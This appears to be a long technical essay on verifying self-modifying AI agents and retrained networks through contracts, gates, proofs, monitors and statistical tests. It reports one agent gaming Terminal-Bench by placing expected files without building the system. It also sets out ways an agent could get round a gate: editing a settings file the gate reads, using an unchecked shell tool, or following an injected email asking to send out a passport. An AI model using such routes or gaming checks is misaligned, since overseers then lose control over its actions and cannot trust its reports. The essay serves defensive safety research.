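The programs in SEVerA can't call a model directly. Every call goes through a wrapper with its own contract, which Banerjee and colleagues call a Formally Guarded Generative Model. For the motor command, a wrapper could look like this:

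    repeat up to 5 times:
        write a prompt from x and the last error
        u := model(prompt)
        if 0 ≤ u ≤ 10, return u
        otherwise, record which condition failed
    return 2x

The last line is the fallback, an ordinary program that a verifier has already proved to meet the contract. If the model first replies 12, the next prompt includes the error that u ≤ 10 failed. If the model then replies 9, the wrapper returns 9. After five bad replies it returns 2x.

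The wrapper provably meets K because the returned value either passed the check or came from the fallback, and in both cases it lies between 0 and 10. The proof does not depend on the model's weights, so the guarantee holds for any model, including a retrained one.

The check has to give the exact answer for each reply, so Banerjee and colleagues don't allow "for every" in a wrapper's contract. This restriction matters if the model's reply is a new control routine instead of a number, because the routine has to meet K for all readings, and a test on one reading can't show that it does. The wrapper could instead run a verifier with a time limit and accept the routine only if the verifier finds a proof.

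The system works in four stages:

1. Ideation: the planner proposes wrappers, each with a contract, a program that writes the prompt, and a fallback. The verifier built into Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, checks the fallbacks.
2. Search: the planner writes a program in a restricted part of Dafny that can call the wrappers.
3. Verification: Dafny tries to prove that the whole program meets the user's contract, using only the wrappers' contracts. If it can't, the planner sees which paths through the program failed and tries again.
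4. Learning: if the models' weights are accessible, the system tunes them to raise the score and to pass the wrappers' checks more often.

The system repeats this for up to 10 rounds and returns the verified program with the highest score.

In one test problem, the system has to recover the formula √(1.23x) from noisy data. The user knows that the answer is at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for larger x, so the contract requires these bounds. The planner first proposed ax + b, where two guarded neural networks output values of a and b between 0 and 1. Dafny rejected this because both networks could output 0. Its second proposal was ax^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8, which meets the contract for every permitted a and d. Training then produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which almost exactly matches the hidden formula.

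Banerjee and colleagues compared SEVerA with the model alone and with the best earlier method for each task. In each cell, the first figure is the share of test cases that broke the contract and the second is the share that succeeded:

| Task | Model alone | Earlier method | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|
| annotating programs, HumanEvalDafny | 8.1% / 73.7% | 4.0% / 86.9% | 0% / 97.0% |
| annotating programs, DafnyBench | 10.3% / 68.7% | 8.2% / 81.6% | 0% / 89.1% |
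| customer service, retail | 76.3% / 11.3% | 0% / 42.2% | 0% / 53.6% |
| customer service, airline | 68.4% / 13.2% | 0% / 39.4% | 0% / 52.6% |
| writing mathematical expressions | 10.6% / 38.3% | 2.1% / 44.7% | 0% / 66.0% |

The language model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the program-annotation task and the much smaller Qwen3-8B for the others. Only the result in the last row involved tuning a language model's weights, and without that tuning SEVerA scored 53.2% in that row.

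The zeros in the last column follow from the proof, so we can expect them on new inputs too. The success rates are measurements, some of them from small samples. On the airline test, SEVerA's lead over the earlier method is only five conversations out of 38.

The contract also seems to have helped the planner find better programs. When Banerjee and colleagues ran the same search without the contract, the airline agent broke the rules in 25.5% of cases and succeeded in only 44.7%. In a separate test on 35 formula-recovery problems, SEVerA produced a verified program for 33.

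The agent's usefulness still depends on the model, although meeting the contract does not. The fallback for annotating programs is to return the program unchanged, so if the model never produced an acceptable annotation, the agent would meet its contract every time without annotating anything.

The guarantee also depends on a trusted core, which includes Dafny and the tool that translates it into Python, as well as the facts and checking functions that the user supplies. If the function that encodes an airline's refund rules contains a mistake, the agent can break the real rules while its measured violation rate stays at zero.

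### Gates outside the editable part

SEVerA's planner has no access to the verifier. This separation is harder to maintain when an agent edits the harness it is running in. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy et al., 2026) lets an agent edit its harness in the middle of a task. The coding agent in *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) edits its own code over months of use. The agents in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) rewrite the way they search for mathematical proofs. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain et al., 2026) requires that an agent can undo any change it makes to its harness.

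These systems have quite different contracts:

| System | What the gate requires | What holds afterwards | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exo | the new harness builds | the new harness is running, and the record of past actions is intact | a guardian program outside the harness |
| EvoUndo | the change helps with the task, and its undo program works in nearly all hidden test states | the agent can probably undo the change | a separate verifier |
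| Ouroboros | reviewers approve the exact edit | the new code is what the reviewers saw | fixed pre-checks and a panel of AI models |
| Lean proof agents | the new harness runs and gives output in the right format | every theorem that counts as solved has a valid proof | a fixed program that runs the Lean proof checker |

Exo's contract lets an agent add to its history but not delete or overwrite any of it. It also keeps the old harness running unless the guardian accepts a new one. An agent therefore can't destroy the evidence of a failed edit, and it can return to an earlier version. But the default guardian checks only that the new code builds, so it would accept u := 15. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts don't guarantee better behaviour.

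The agents made useful edits under these rules. Krentsel and colleagues compared Exo with the same starting harness without self-editing. On new tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark built around everyday apps, Exo cut the model cost by 61%, or 43% including the cost of learning, with the same 96.9% pass rate. On 20 incidents in online services, it cut the median time to a diagnosis by 35%. These results are weak evidence about the gate, because they don't measure how many harmful edits it would stop.

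Going back means restoring data as well as code. If an edit raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the agent has to save the old value first. It also has to record whether the setting existed at all, since undoing the change might mean deleting it. EvoUndo makes this a postcondition:

    { the state is s }
    save what the undo program needs;   make the change;   undo it
    { the state is s }

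The triple should hold for every s, but EvoUndo tests it on samples. The agent develops its undo program on 10 states, and the verifier then tries it on 40 hidden ones. Twenty of these are ordinary variations, and the other 20 differ more deeply, for instance in how the settings are nested. The undo program must work on at least 19 states in each group. The verifier also tracks what the change affects, so an agent can't pass by leaving some effects off its list.

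Sah and colleagues gave a model 600 tasks that called for a change to the harness. The change helped in 478 cases, but the undo program failed in 197 of those (about 41%), and repeated attempts at repair fixed none of them. Most of the 197 needed operations that the undo language lacked, such as restoring a list of components to its original order. An automatic method with access to the hidden information could fix 191 of the failures in a richer language. Of these 191, 143 could not be fixed in the original language, and the model fixed 142 of them once it had the richer one. The original language could handle the other 48, and the model fixed 38 of them after seeing exactly which parts of the state were wrong.

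However, the verifier compares only the starting and ending states, so an undo program that briefly sent 15 to the motor before restoring every setting could pass. The postcondition also covers only the parts of the state that EvoUndo models, and no undo program can take back a command that has already moved the motor.

Ouroboros relies on judgement more than the other systems do. When the agent proposes an edit, the gate computes a fingerprint of it, collects the reviews, and checks the fingerprint again before installing the edit. This prevents the agent from changing the code after the reviewers have seen it. The owner chooses how much the agent may change. The strictest mode blocks all edits to the agent's own code, and the middle mode protects the files that govern the agent. The loosest mode allows edits to those files too, subject to review, so the agent can change part of the gate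 itself. In every mode, the stop command remains outside the agent's control because a supervising program reads it first.

One copy of Ouroboros had been running and editing itself for 161 days when Razzhigaev and colleagues reported on it. They give benchmark results only for frozen versions. One of these passed 387 of 445 trials on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. An audit found that in one passing trial, the agent had placed the expected files on a web server without building the system that was supposed to put them there. Not counting that pass lowers the score from 86.97% to 86.74%. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the reviewers approve a bad edit.

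Like Milawa, the Lean proof agents separate an untrusted search for proofs from a trusted program that checks them. That program ignores the agent's reports of success and checks each proof again in Lean, a proof assistant. It also rejects any proof that contains Lean's placeholder for a missing step or a command that could replace the theorem with an easier one.

On 244 problems not used in the rewriting, the original agent solved 12.7% and the best later agent solved 45.1%. The agent's training problems got harder as it improved. When Li and colleagues kept those problems fixed, the best agent they tested solved 32.0%. They ran each version of the experiment once and tested only two agents from the fixed version, so the evidence that harder problems helped is weaker than the evidence that the agent improved. The solve rate also sometimes fell from one generation to the next. The gate allows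 this because it guarantees only that each proof is valid.

### A proof with every action

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, lets a computer safely run code from a stranger. The stranger sends the code with a proof that it is safe, and the computer checks the proof before running the code, so, as with Milawa, nobody has to trust whoever found the proof. For a control routine, the proof would have to show that 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 implies the routine's weakest precondition, which is what the gate for K checks. The computer derives this statement from the code it received, so a proof about some other routine won't pass.

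Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply the idea to AI agents. The agent runs inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, and can affect the world only through a fixed set of tools. Every tool call has to come with a proof in Lean. The Airlock works out the statement to prove from the contract, a description of each tool, and what the agent has seen:

    for every state that the agent cannot rule out,
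    and every response that the tool's description allows:
        the contract holds throughout the call

Their example is an agent that books a family's trip. It may spend at most €2,000 and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. The ratings come from a separate AI model that both sides agreed on beforehand. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no proof exists and the Airlock refuses the call. The hotel then gets a 5, which rules it out for good because asking again returns the same rating. Another hotel gets an 8, and the agent books it for €900. Later, an email tells the agent to send the family's passport to an unknown address. The Airlock refuses that call too, without having to recognise the email as an attack.

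The requirement to cover every state the agent can't rule out matters when the agent is missing information. Suppose the agent has spent €900 and tries to book a second hotel for €600, but the connection fails. The total might now be €900 or €1,500. A third booking for €700 would be within budget if the second booking failed, but if it went through, the total would be €2,200, which is over budget. So the agent can't prove the third booking is safe until it finds out whether the second one went through.

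Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for every agent, including a malicious one. So an agent inside the Airlock could rewrite its entire harness without breaking the contract, and no gate would have to examine the rewrite. But the agent has to find a new proof for each action, while SEVerA proves a program once for all inputs. Both sides also have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software, and the descriptions of the tools.

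### One harness edit, worked through

Suppose version 7 of the motor's harness asks a model for one command and limits it to the range 0 to 10. The agent proposes to ask three times and use the middle answer, so that one strange reply won't matter:

    a := model(x);   b := model(x);   c := model(x)
    u := median(a, b, c)
    send(u)

The tool that moves the motor, send, needs a contract too. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) give every tool a Hoare triple. The harness checks the precondition before the call. It checks the postcondition before adding the result to the facts the agent relies on, and discards a result that fails. For send, the triple could be:

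    {0 ≤ u ≤ 10}  send(u)  {the motor confirms that it received u}

The bounds have to be in the precondition, because by the time the harness checks the postcondition the motor has already moved.

To admit the edit, the gate needs a proof that u is between 0 and 10 whatever the model replies. There isn't one, since the replies might be 8, 35 and 40, and the median is then 35. The agent adds the line u := min(max(u, 0), 10) before send, and now the proof is easy. We can write the contract for installing this corrected version 8:

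    { version 7 is running, and no pass is in progress,
      the gate has checked a proof that version 8 calls send
          only with 0 ≤ u ≤ 10, whatever the model replies,
      the code to be installed is the code in that proof,
      the edit changes only files in the harness folder,
      and the gate holds a copy of version 7 }
    install version 8
    { version 8 is running,
      every command it sends is between 0 and 10,
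      the gate and the stop command work as before,
      and the gate can reinstall version 7 }

One way this contract can fail is that the specification leaves something out. If each model call takes half a second and the motor needs a command every second, version 8 will always be late, even though all its commands are within bounds. Version 8 might also save its memory in a format that version 7 can't read, which would make the copy of version 7 useless. Banerjee and colleagues' results show the effect of a missing condition. Without the contract, SEVerA's agents got 88.9% of the HumanEvalDafny programs past the verifier, but only 84.8% both passed and were still the original program with annotations added.

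The edit might also change what the gate checks without touching the gate's code. Suppose the gate reads the upper limit of 10 from a settings file, and the file is in the harness folder because the harness uses it too. The agent can raise the limit to 50. The gate then accepts a correct proof that the value is at most 50, and the motor can receive 35. To prevent this, the gate needs its own copy of everything it reads. Li and colleagues protect their proof checker's settings as well as its code, and they run the agent's code in a separate process on a copy of its files.

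The last danger is a tool that the proof doesn't cover. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could run any command on its computer's command line. If version 8 has such a tool, the model can write straight to the motor's port without using send. Because we assumed that the model may reply with anything, we also have to assume that it may run any command the operating system permits. The proof about send is then useful only if the operating system blocks every other route to the motor and the gate, so the operating system becomes part of the trusted core. A wrong description of a tool can do the same damage. If an update to the motor's software makes send double its input, a command of 8 satisfies the contract but reaches the motor as 16.

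## Stating and proving contracts for neural network weights

The agents in the last section edit the program around a model and leave its weights alone. When a system retrains its own network, the rewrite is a long list of new numbers. Suppose the control routine is now a small network f with weights w, and training has produced new weights v. The contract K for installing them is:

    { for every x from 0 to 5:   0 ≤ f(v, x) ≤ 10 }
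    w := v
    { for every x from 0 to 5:   0 ≤ f(w, x) ≤ 10 }

This is Hoare's rule for assignment again. The gate can treat training as an untrusted search, as Milawa treats the search for proofs, and examine only the finished weights. The designer still has to write the condition, and the gate has to check it. For K, only the check is hard, but for much of what people want from a language model, nobody can yet write the condition.

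### What people can write down

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. The precondition usually gives a range for each input, which defines a box, and the postcondition is a set of inequalities on the outputs. The problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) include networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision and networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last.

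Even for a simple image classifier, nobody can write the condition people want, such as a formula for "every photograph of a stop sign". Researchers instead take one photograph, allow every pixel to change slightly, and try to prove that the label stays the same. Such a proof covers a vast number of images, but all of them are nearly identical to the original.

A designer might want a postcondition that a language model stays honest after an update. If honesty means stating only what is true, the postcondition needs a formula for the truth of any English sentence. If it means stating only what the model believes, the postcondition needs a way to read beliefs from the weights. The designer could instead require approved answers to 1,000 questions, but a model could pass and lie about everything else. The designer could also have a second network score each answer for honesty and require a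 score of at least 0.9. That condition is precise, but it constrains only the second network's scores, so a false answer that scores 0.95 satisfies it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that we can state bounds on a language model's output, such as that the probability of each next word lies between 0 and 1, but that those are not the properties we care about.

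*Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool that works backwards from a network, using the pattern of active neurons to infer preconditions that guarantee a chosen postcondition. This resembles Dijkstra's calculation, but somebody still has to choose the postcondition.

### Why a small change has wide effects

With ordinary code, the frame rule lets a prover ignore whatever an edit doesn't touch. To see why this doesn't help with weights, take a network with two hidden units, the intermediate values between input and output:

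    h1  =  max(x, 0)
    h2  =  max(x − 3, 0)
    u   =  h1 − h2 + 2

The function max(·, 0), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For readings of 1, 3 and 5, this network outputs 3, 5 and 5.

Suppose the designer wants the command at a reading of 1 to be 4 instead of 3. In a program, someone could add the line "if x = 1 then u := 4", which affects no other reading. In the network, training might raise the weight on h1 from 1 to 2. The command at a reading of 1 is then 4, but the command at a reading of 5 has doubled to 10. The frame rule still guarantees that every other memory cell is unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that the network behaves the same at other readings, because they all use the same weight.

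Researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the full model on every tested input but stop matching when one of those inputs changes slightly. If a designer tried to preserve honesty by leaving certain weights unchanged, a list of those weights based on tests would have the same weakness.

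The same behaviour can also come from different weights. For readings from 0 to 5, h1 is just x, and we can replace it with two units:

    max(x − 2, 0)  −  max(2 − x, 0)  +  2   =   x

The new network sends exactly the same commands, but it has two more units that switch on or off within the range, which can make a proof harder to find. One set of VNN-COMP problems, Relusplitter, uses this idea to turn a network into an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to prove. A retrained network could therefore still meet its contract but become too hard for the gate to verify.

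### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest verifiers calculate a range for each unit, layer by layer. For the original network and readings from 0 to 5:

    h1 is between 0 and 5
    h2 is between 0 and 2
    u  is at least 0 − 2 + 2 = 0  and at most  5 − 0 + 2 = 7

The range from 0 to 7 lies inside the range from 0 to 10, so K holds for every reading.

Now change the weight on h1 to 2. The ranges for h1 and h2 are the same as before, but the last line has to be redone:

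    u  =  2 × h1 − h2 + 2
    u  is at least 0 − 2 + 2 = 0  and at most  10 − 0 + 2 = 12

The proof fails, although the new network meets K. The verifier computes the bound of 12 by taking h1 as 5 and h2 as 0, but no reading produces both. This kind of verifier is sound but incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove something true.

A better verifier splits the problem at x = 3, where h2 switches on, and keeps track of how each unit depends on x:

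    x from 0 to 3:    u = 2x + 2                  between 2 and 8
    x from 3 to 5:    u = 2x − (x − 3) + 2 = x + 5    between 8 and 10

Both ranges are within bounds, so K holds. If the weight rises to 3, the network sends 15 at a reading of 5, which is a counterexample to K.

The leading tools combine these two steps by bounding each unit with linear formulas and splitting cases when the bounds are too loose. Every unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof that the general problem is NP-hard and explains that this is why verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete.

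We can also find which values of a, the weight on h1, are safe. The command equals 2, 3a + 2 and 5a at readings 0, 3 and 5, and is linear between them. K therefore holds exactly when a is between 0 and 2, which is the weakest precondition on that weight. Interval bounds alone prove K only when a is between 0 and 1.6.

A gate could approve the range once and then let training change *a* within it without a new proof. One VNN-COMP entrant, NNV, can analyse changes to weights. But the permitted ranges shrink when several weights may change at once. If training may also raise the constant 2 to as much as 3, interval bounds allow *a* to reach only 1.4.

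### What verifiers handled in 2026

The winner of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Some of its results were:

| Problem set | Weights per network | What the verifier had to decide | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | whether advice to aircraft meets safety rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
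| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | whether small changes to an image can alter its label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | the same, for networks of the type used in language models | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | the same, with changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first attempts to verify the aircraft networks took up to several days per property, and some never finished. Three tools have now solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

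The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network but failed on 77 of 200 for transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain more kinds of non-linear steps than ReLU networks. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the ViT set excludes problems that a basic method could solve.

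Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT problems. These results may be right, but the set contains almost no properties known to be false, so it can't show whether a tool reports proofs of false properties. ACT gave 10 incorrect answers on other sets.

Language models are far larger than any of these networks. Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger ViT network. Memory is one obstacle to verifying them. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that standard tools have to fit their matrices on a single graphics processor, and it adapts methods from large-scale training to spread the work over several.

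*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about attention in GPT-2, a small 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Attention determines how much each word draws on the others. For very small changes to the input, the paper's method certified one property of the second layer in 47.9% of 480 cases, compared with 0.2% for CROWN, the older method on which α,β-CROWN builds. But a certificate about attention in the second of GPT-2's 12 layers doesn't bound the model's final output.

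The verifier also becomes part of the trusted core. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the judges counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second and gave no incorrect answers. That is encouraging for a system that might write its own verifier, but it doesn't show that Vibecheck is sound. A verifier could stay outside the trusted core if a simple checker could check its proofs, as in Milawa. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

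Rounding is another problem. Our second network reaches 10 in exact arithmetic, so a tiny rounding error on a real processor could push the command above the limit. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, and Ladner and colleagues found that results very close to a boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. A designer can leave a margin, for instance by requiring the verifier to prove a limit of 9.99.

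### Reusing the old proof

If a system retrains every hour, a proof that takes a day finishes too late to be useful, so it helps if the gate can reuse earlier work. Reuse is straightforward when the parts of a design are separate. *Learning to Formulate* (2026) describes a system that records which proofs depend on which definitions. After a change, it rechecks only the affected proofs, which is sound if the record is complete and has no circular dependencies. For a neural network, a training step usually changes every weight, so every proof is affected.

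The gate can reuse some intermediate results after a smaller update. In the original network, any h1 from 0 to 8 and any h2 from 0 to 2 produce a command between 0 and 10. The gate can store this fact, called a template. Suppose an update changes only the first layer, so that h1 becomes max(1.4x, 0). Its new range is 0 to 7, which lies within the template's range, so the gate can prove K without rechecking the output layer. If the update changes the output layer, the gate can no longer use the template to prove K.

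Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when templates save time on a network that doesn't change. A template has to be broad enough to cover many problems, but a broad template leaves more units that might be on or off, and the bounds may then be too loose to prove anything. In some cases, templates were very unlikely to help. They developed a method for deciding where to use templates and when to do without them, which was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of using them. The gain is modest, and a fully retrained network is a harder case.

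Two earlier tools, FANC (2022) and IVAN (2023), deal with changed networks. FANC transfers bounds from one network to approximate versions of it. IVAN reuses the case splits that worked before. In our example, x = 3 would still be a good place to split if the weight on h1 fell from 2 to 1.9. The verifier would have to calculate new bounds on each side, but it wouldn't have to search for the split. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses the combinations of cases that an earlier search ruled out to answer new questions about a fixed network, and gives conditions under which the reuse is sound.

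### Bounding the difference

The gate can also check how far the new network's outputs can be from the old one's. Subtracting the two networks' separate output ranges gives a loose bound. The original network's interval bounds are 0 and 7, so comparing it with an exact copy of itself gives a difference anywhere from −7 to 7, even though the true difference is 0.

Differential verifiers instead track the difference between the old and new networks through the layers. When the weight on h1 rises from 1 to 2, the hidden units stay the same, so the command increases by h1, which is between 0 and 5. A case split shows that the old command was between 2 and 5. The new command is therefore between 2 and 10, and K holds without a separate proof for the new network.

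ReluDiff and NeuroDiff introduced tools of this kind in 2020. *SimCert* (2026) explains that NeuroDiff gets tighter bounds by using linear formulas where ReluDiff uses plain numbers. Later methods track the difference more closely. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes one that finds a difference of 0 between identical networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also splits the analysis into cases. For instance, if the inputs to two matching ReLUs are both negative, both outputs are 0, however much the inputs differ. According to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), differential methods do better than standard verifiers when the networks have the same structure and similar weights, which is what a short training run produces.

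This approach is attractive for properties such as honesty, because a designer who trusts the old model can require the new one to behave similarly without defining the property. But a small numerical difference can reverse an answer. If the old model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 and "no" 0.49, moving 0.01 from "yes" to "no" makes "no" more likely. Small differences also add up over many updates, so the gate should compare every successor with the same reference network, as Milawa does with its checkers.

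### Repair with a guarantee

When a network fails its contract, the system can search for new weights that provably meet it. Suppose the weight a on h1 is 3, and the motor receives 15 at a reading of 5. If we keep the hidden units fixed, K requires only that 3a + 2 and 5a lie between 0 and 10. The permitted weight closest to 3 is 2, and with that weight the network meets K for every reading.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) was an early paper on finding such repairs, and *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* followed in 2023. The tool NNrepair uses Prophecy to infer the correct behaviour, then solves for weights that produce it.

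*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for repairing classifiers that treat people differently because of a sensitive attribute such as sex. The method uses interval bounds to find weights that give the same result when only that attribute changes. At best, the repaired behaviour extended to 95.93% of a full dataset and 93.16% of the whole input space, so a contract that requires it for every input would still fail.

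A repair can also change behaviour that was fine. Lowering a from 3 to 2 changes the command from 5 to 4 when the reading is 1, although 5 was within bounds. If the original command matters, the designer has to include it in the contract.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

All these proofs are about the network's numerical outputs. To show that the motor never overheats, a prover also needs a description of the motor. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general programme for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. The world model only has to cover effects relevant to the specification, but it should cover all of them and overestimate the possibilities where it is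 uncertain.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs work on complete systems of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having one. Even with such rules, he argues, accurate enough models and data would be hard for software to obtain. He concludes that we should be extremely sceptical of claims that verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the programme moves the problem without solving it, since someone must then show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time studying the threats directly.

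Supporters reply that powerful AI systems will attack infrastructure in ways that ordinary engineering never had to withstand, and that only a proof can cover every attack available to a given kind of adversary. They also expect AI to make formal methods much easier to use. Some stress that the programme sometimes accepts a calculated bound on the probability of harm instead of a complete formal proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats Dickson's essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantive written or recorded critiques.

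One VNN-COMP problem set tests whether a neural network can keep a simulated drone stable. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the simulated drone is itself a small neural network, trained to approximate the drone's motion. If a real drone has a bent propeller, the proofs are still valid but no longer describe it. Sasaki (2026) reports on ARCH-COMP, a separate competition for networks that control a changing physical system. The proofs in that competition also depend on equations for the system.

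I think Dickson is right about broad guarantees, such as a proof that an AI system will never cause a disaster. Such a proof would be valuable against adversaries, but that doesn't mean anyone can produce it. His objection is weaker against narrow contracts. For example, engineers can measure how a motor heats up, add a margin, and test their model of the heating before anyone relies on the proof.

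### A verified monitor around an unverified network

If the gate can't prove a contract for the network, it can put a monitor, a small verified program, between the network and the motor, like the limits on a language model's replies. The contract then still holds after every update, as long as training can't change the monitor.

A monitor can also watch the physical system. Suppose the motor must stay below 80 degrees, and its temperature can rise by less than 5 degrees between one check and the moment when a cut-off takes effect. The monitor then has to cut the power at 75:

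    { the motor is below 75 degrees,
      the sensor is accurate,
      and the temperature rises by less than 5 degrees
          before a cut-off can take effect }
    run the network for one pass;
    cut the power if the sensor shows 75 or more
    { the motor stays below 80 degrees }

The last two lines of the precondition are a small world model. If the sensor comes loose, the contract no longer applies.

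This works because the monitor can measure temperature and act before it is too late. No sensor measures honesty, so a monitor for a language model would probably need a second network to judge the text. Ladner and colleagues include safeNLP, a set of problems whose creators suggest screening inputs to larger language systems with small verified classifiers. One classifier recognises when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. Each has about 4,000 weights.

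To state the contract, the researchers paraphrased each sentence, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. The contract required the classifier to give the same label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample is not necessarily a failure on real text, because a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs are also limited, because a new paraphrase may fall outside the box and the language model that produces the numbers is unverified.

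Retraining makes this kind of monitor harder to rely on. If a system learns from replies that pass a filter, training may favour the harmful replies that the filter misses. The filter's contract would still hold after the update, because the filter hasn't changed, but it might cover a smaller share of the replies that reach the filter.

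## Using tests in place of proofs over many rewrites

When a gate can't prove K for a retrained network, it can run the network on many readings and count the failures. For most properties of a language model, such testing is the best anyone can do today. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) proposed judging a system's changes to itself by their observed effect on its performance, because searching for proofs takes too much computation. The precondition for a rewrite is then that the candidate passed a test, which supports a weaker postcondition than a proof would.

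### What a passed test guarantees

Suppose the gate draws sensor readings at random from those the motor meets in service and runs the candidate on each one. If every command stays between 0 and 10, the gate can claim:

    the candidate breaks the bounds on fewer than 0.1% of readings,
    with a 5% chance of error,
    for readings drawn in the same way as the test readings

A candidate that fails on exactly 0.1% of readings passes one trial with probability 0.999 and n independent trials with probability 0.999ⁿ. This probability first drops below 5% when n reaches 2,995, so the gate needs 2,995 trials without a failure.

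The 5% is the chance that a bad candidate passes, which is different from the chance that a passing candidate is bad. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 candidates, of which 10 never fail and 990 are bad enough that each has a 5% chance of passing. All 10 good candidates pass, along with about 50 bad ones, so about five in six of the installed candidates are bad.

### Sharing an error budget

If each of 100 independent rewrites has a 1% chance of wrongly passing its tests, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The designer can limit this chance by setting an error budget for the whole series and giving each rewrite a share. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the shares, even if the rewrites depend on one another.

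If the total chance of a wrong pass is limited to 5% over 100 rewrites, each rewrite is allowed 0.05% and must complete 7,598 trials without a failure. This limit is 100 times stricter than allowing 5% for a single rewrite, but it takes only about 2.5 times as many trials because each extra trial multiplies the chance of a wrong pass by 0.999.

Equal shares don't work if nobody knows how many rewrites there will be. One solution is to give the k-th candidate this share of a total budget δ:

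    share of candidate k  =  δ / (k × (k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n shares add up to δ × (1 − 1/(n + 1)). The total never reaches δ, however long the series gets. For a budget of 5% and a failure rate below 0.1%, the gate needs:

| Candidate | Share of the budget | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 3,688 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 7,693 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 12,210 |
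| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 16,804 |

The count has to include candidates that failed, because each test was another chance for a bad candidate to pass.

### From Seldonian algorithms to the Statistical Gödel Machine

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Philip Thomas and colleagues built this kind of guarantee into machine learning algorithms, which they called Seldonian. The user defines unwanted behaviour and sets the highest acceptable chance of it. The algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a candidate solution and keeps the rest for a safety test. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

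Seldonian algorithms can predict students' grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high on average for men and too low for women, and the Seldonian versions limited this difference. But the guarantee of this limit covers a single run of the algorithm, so a system that keeps rewriting itself also needs an error budget.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, added one. Their Statistical Gödel Machine keeps the Gödel machine's rule that every rewrite needs a justification, but accepts statistical evidence in place of a proof. The gate runs the old and new versions under the same conditions and records the difference in score, on a scale from −1 to 1. It then treats the differences as bets that the new version is better. The gate starts with 1 unit of wealth and updates it after each comparison:

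    wealth  :=  wealth × (1 + stake × difference)

If the new version is no better on average, these bets are fair at best, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting such a version to at most 5%, the gate accepts only when its wealth reaches 20. With a stake of 0.2, a full win multiplies the wealth by 1.2, so 17 full wins in a row are enough. The gate can stop as soon as it reaches the threshold, without choosing the number of comparisons in advance.

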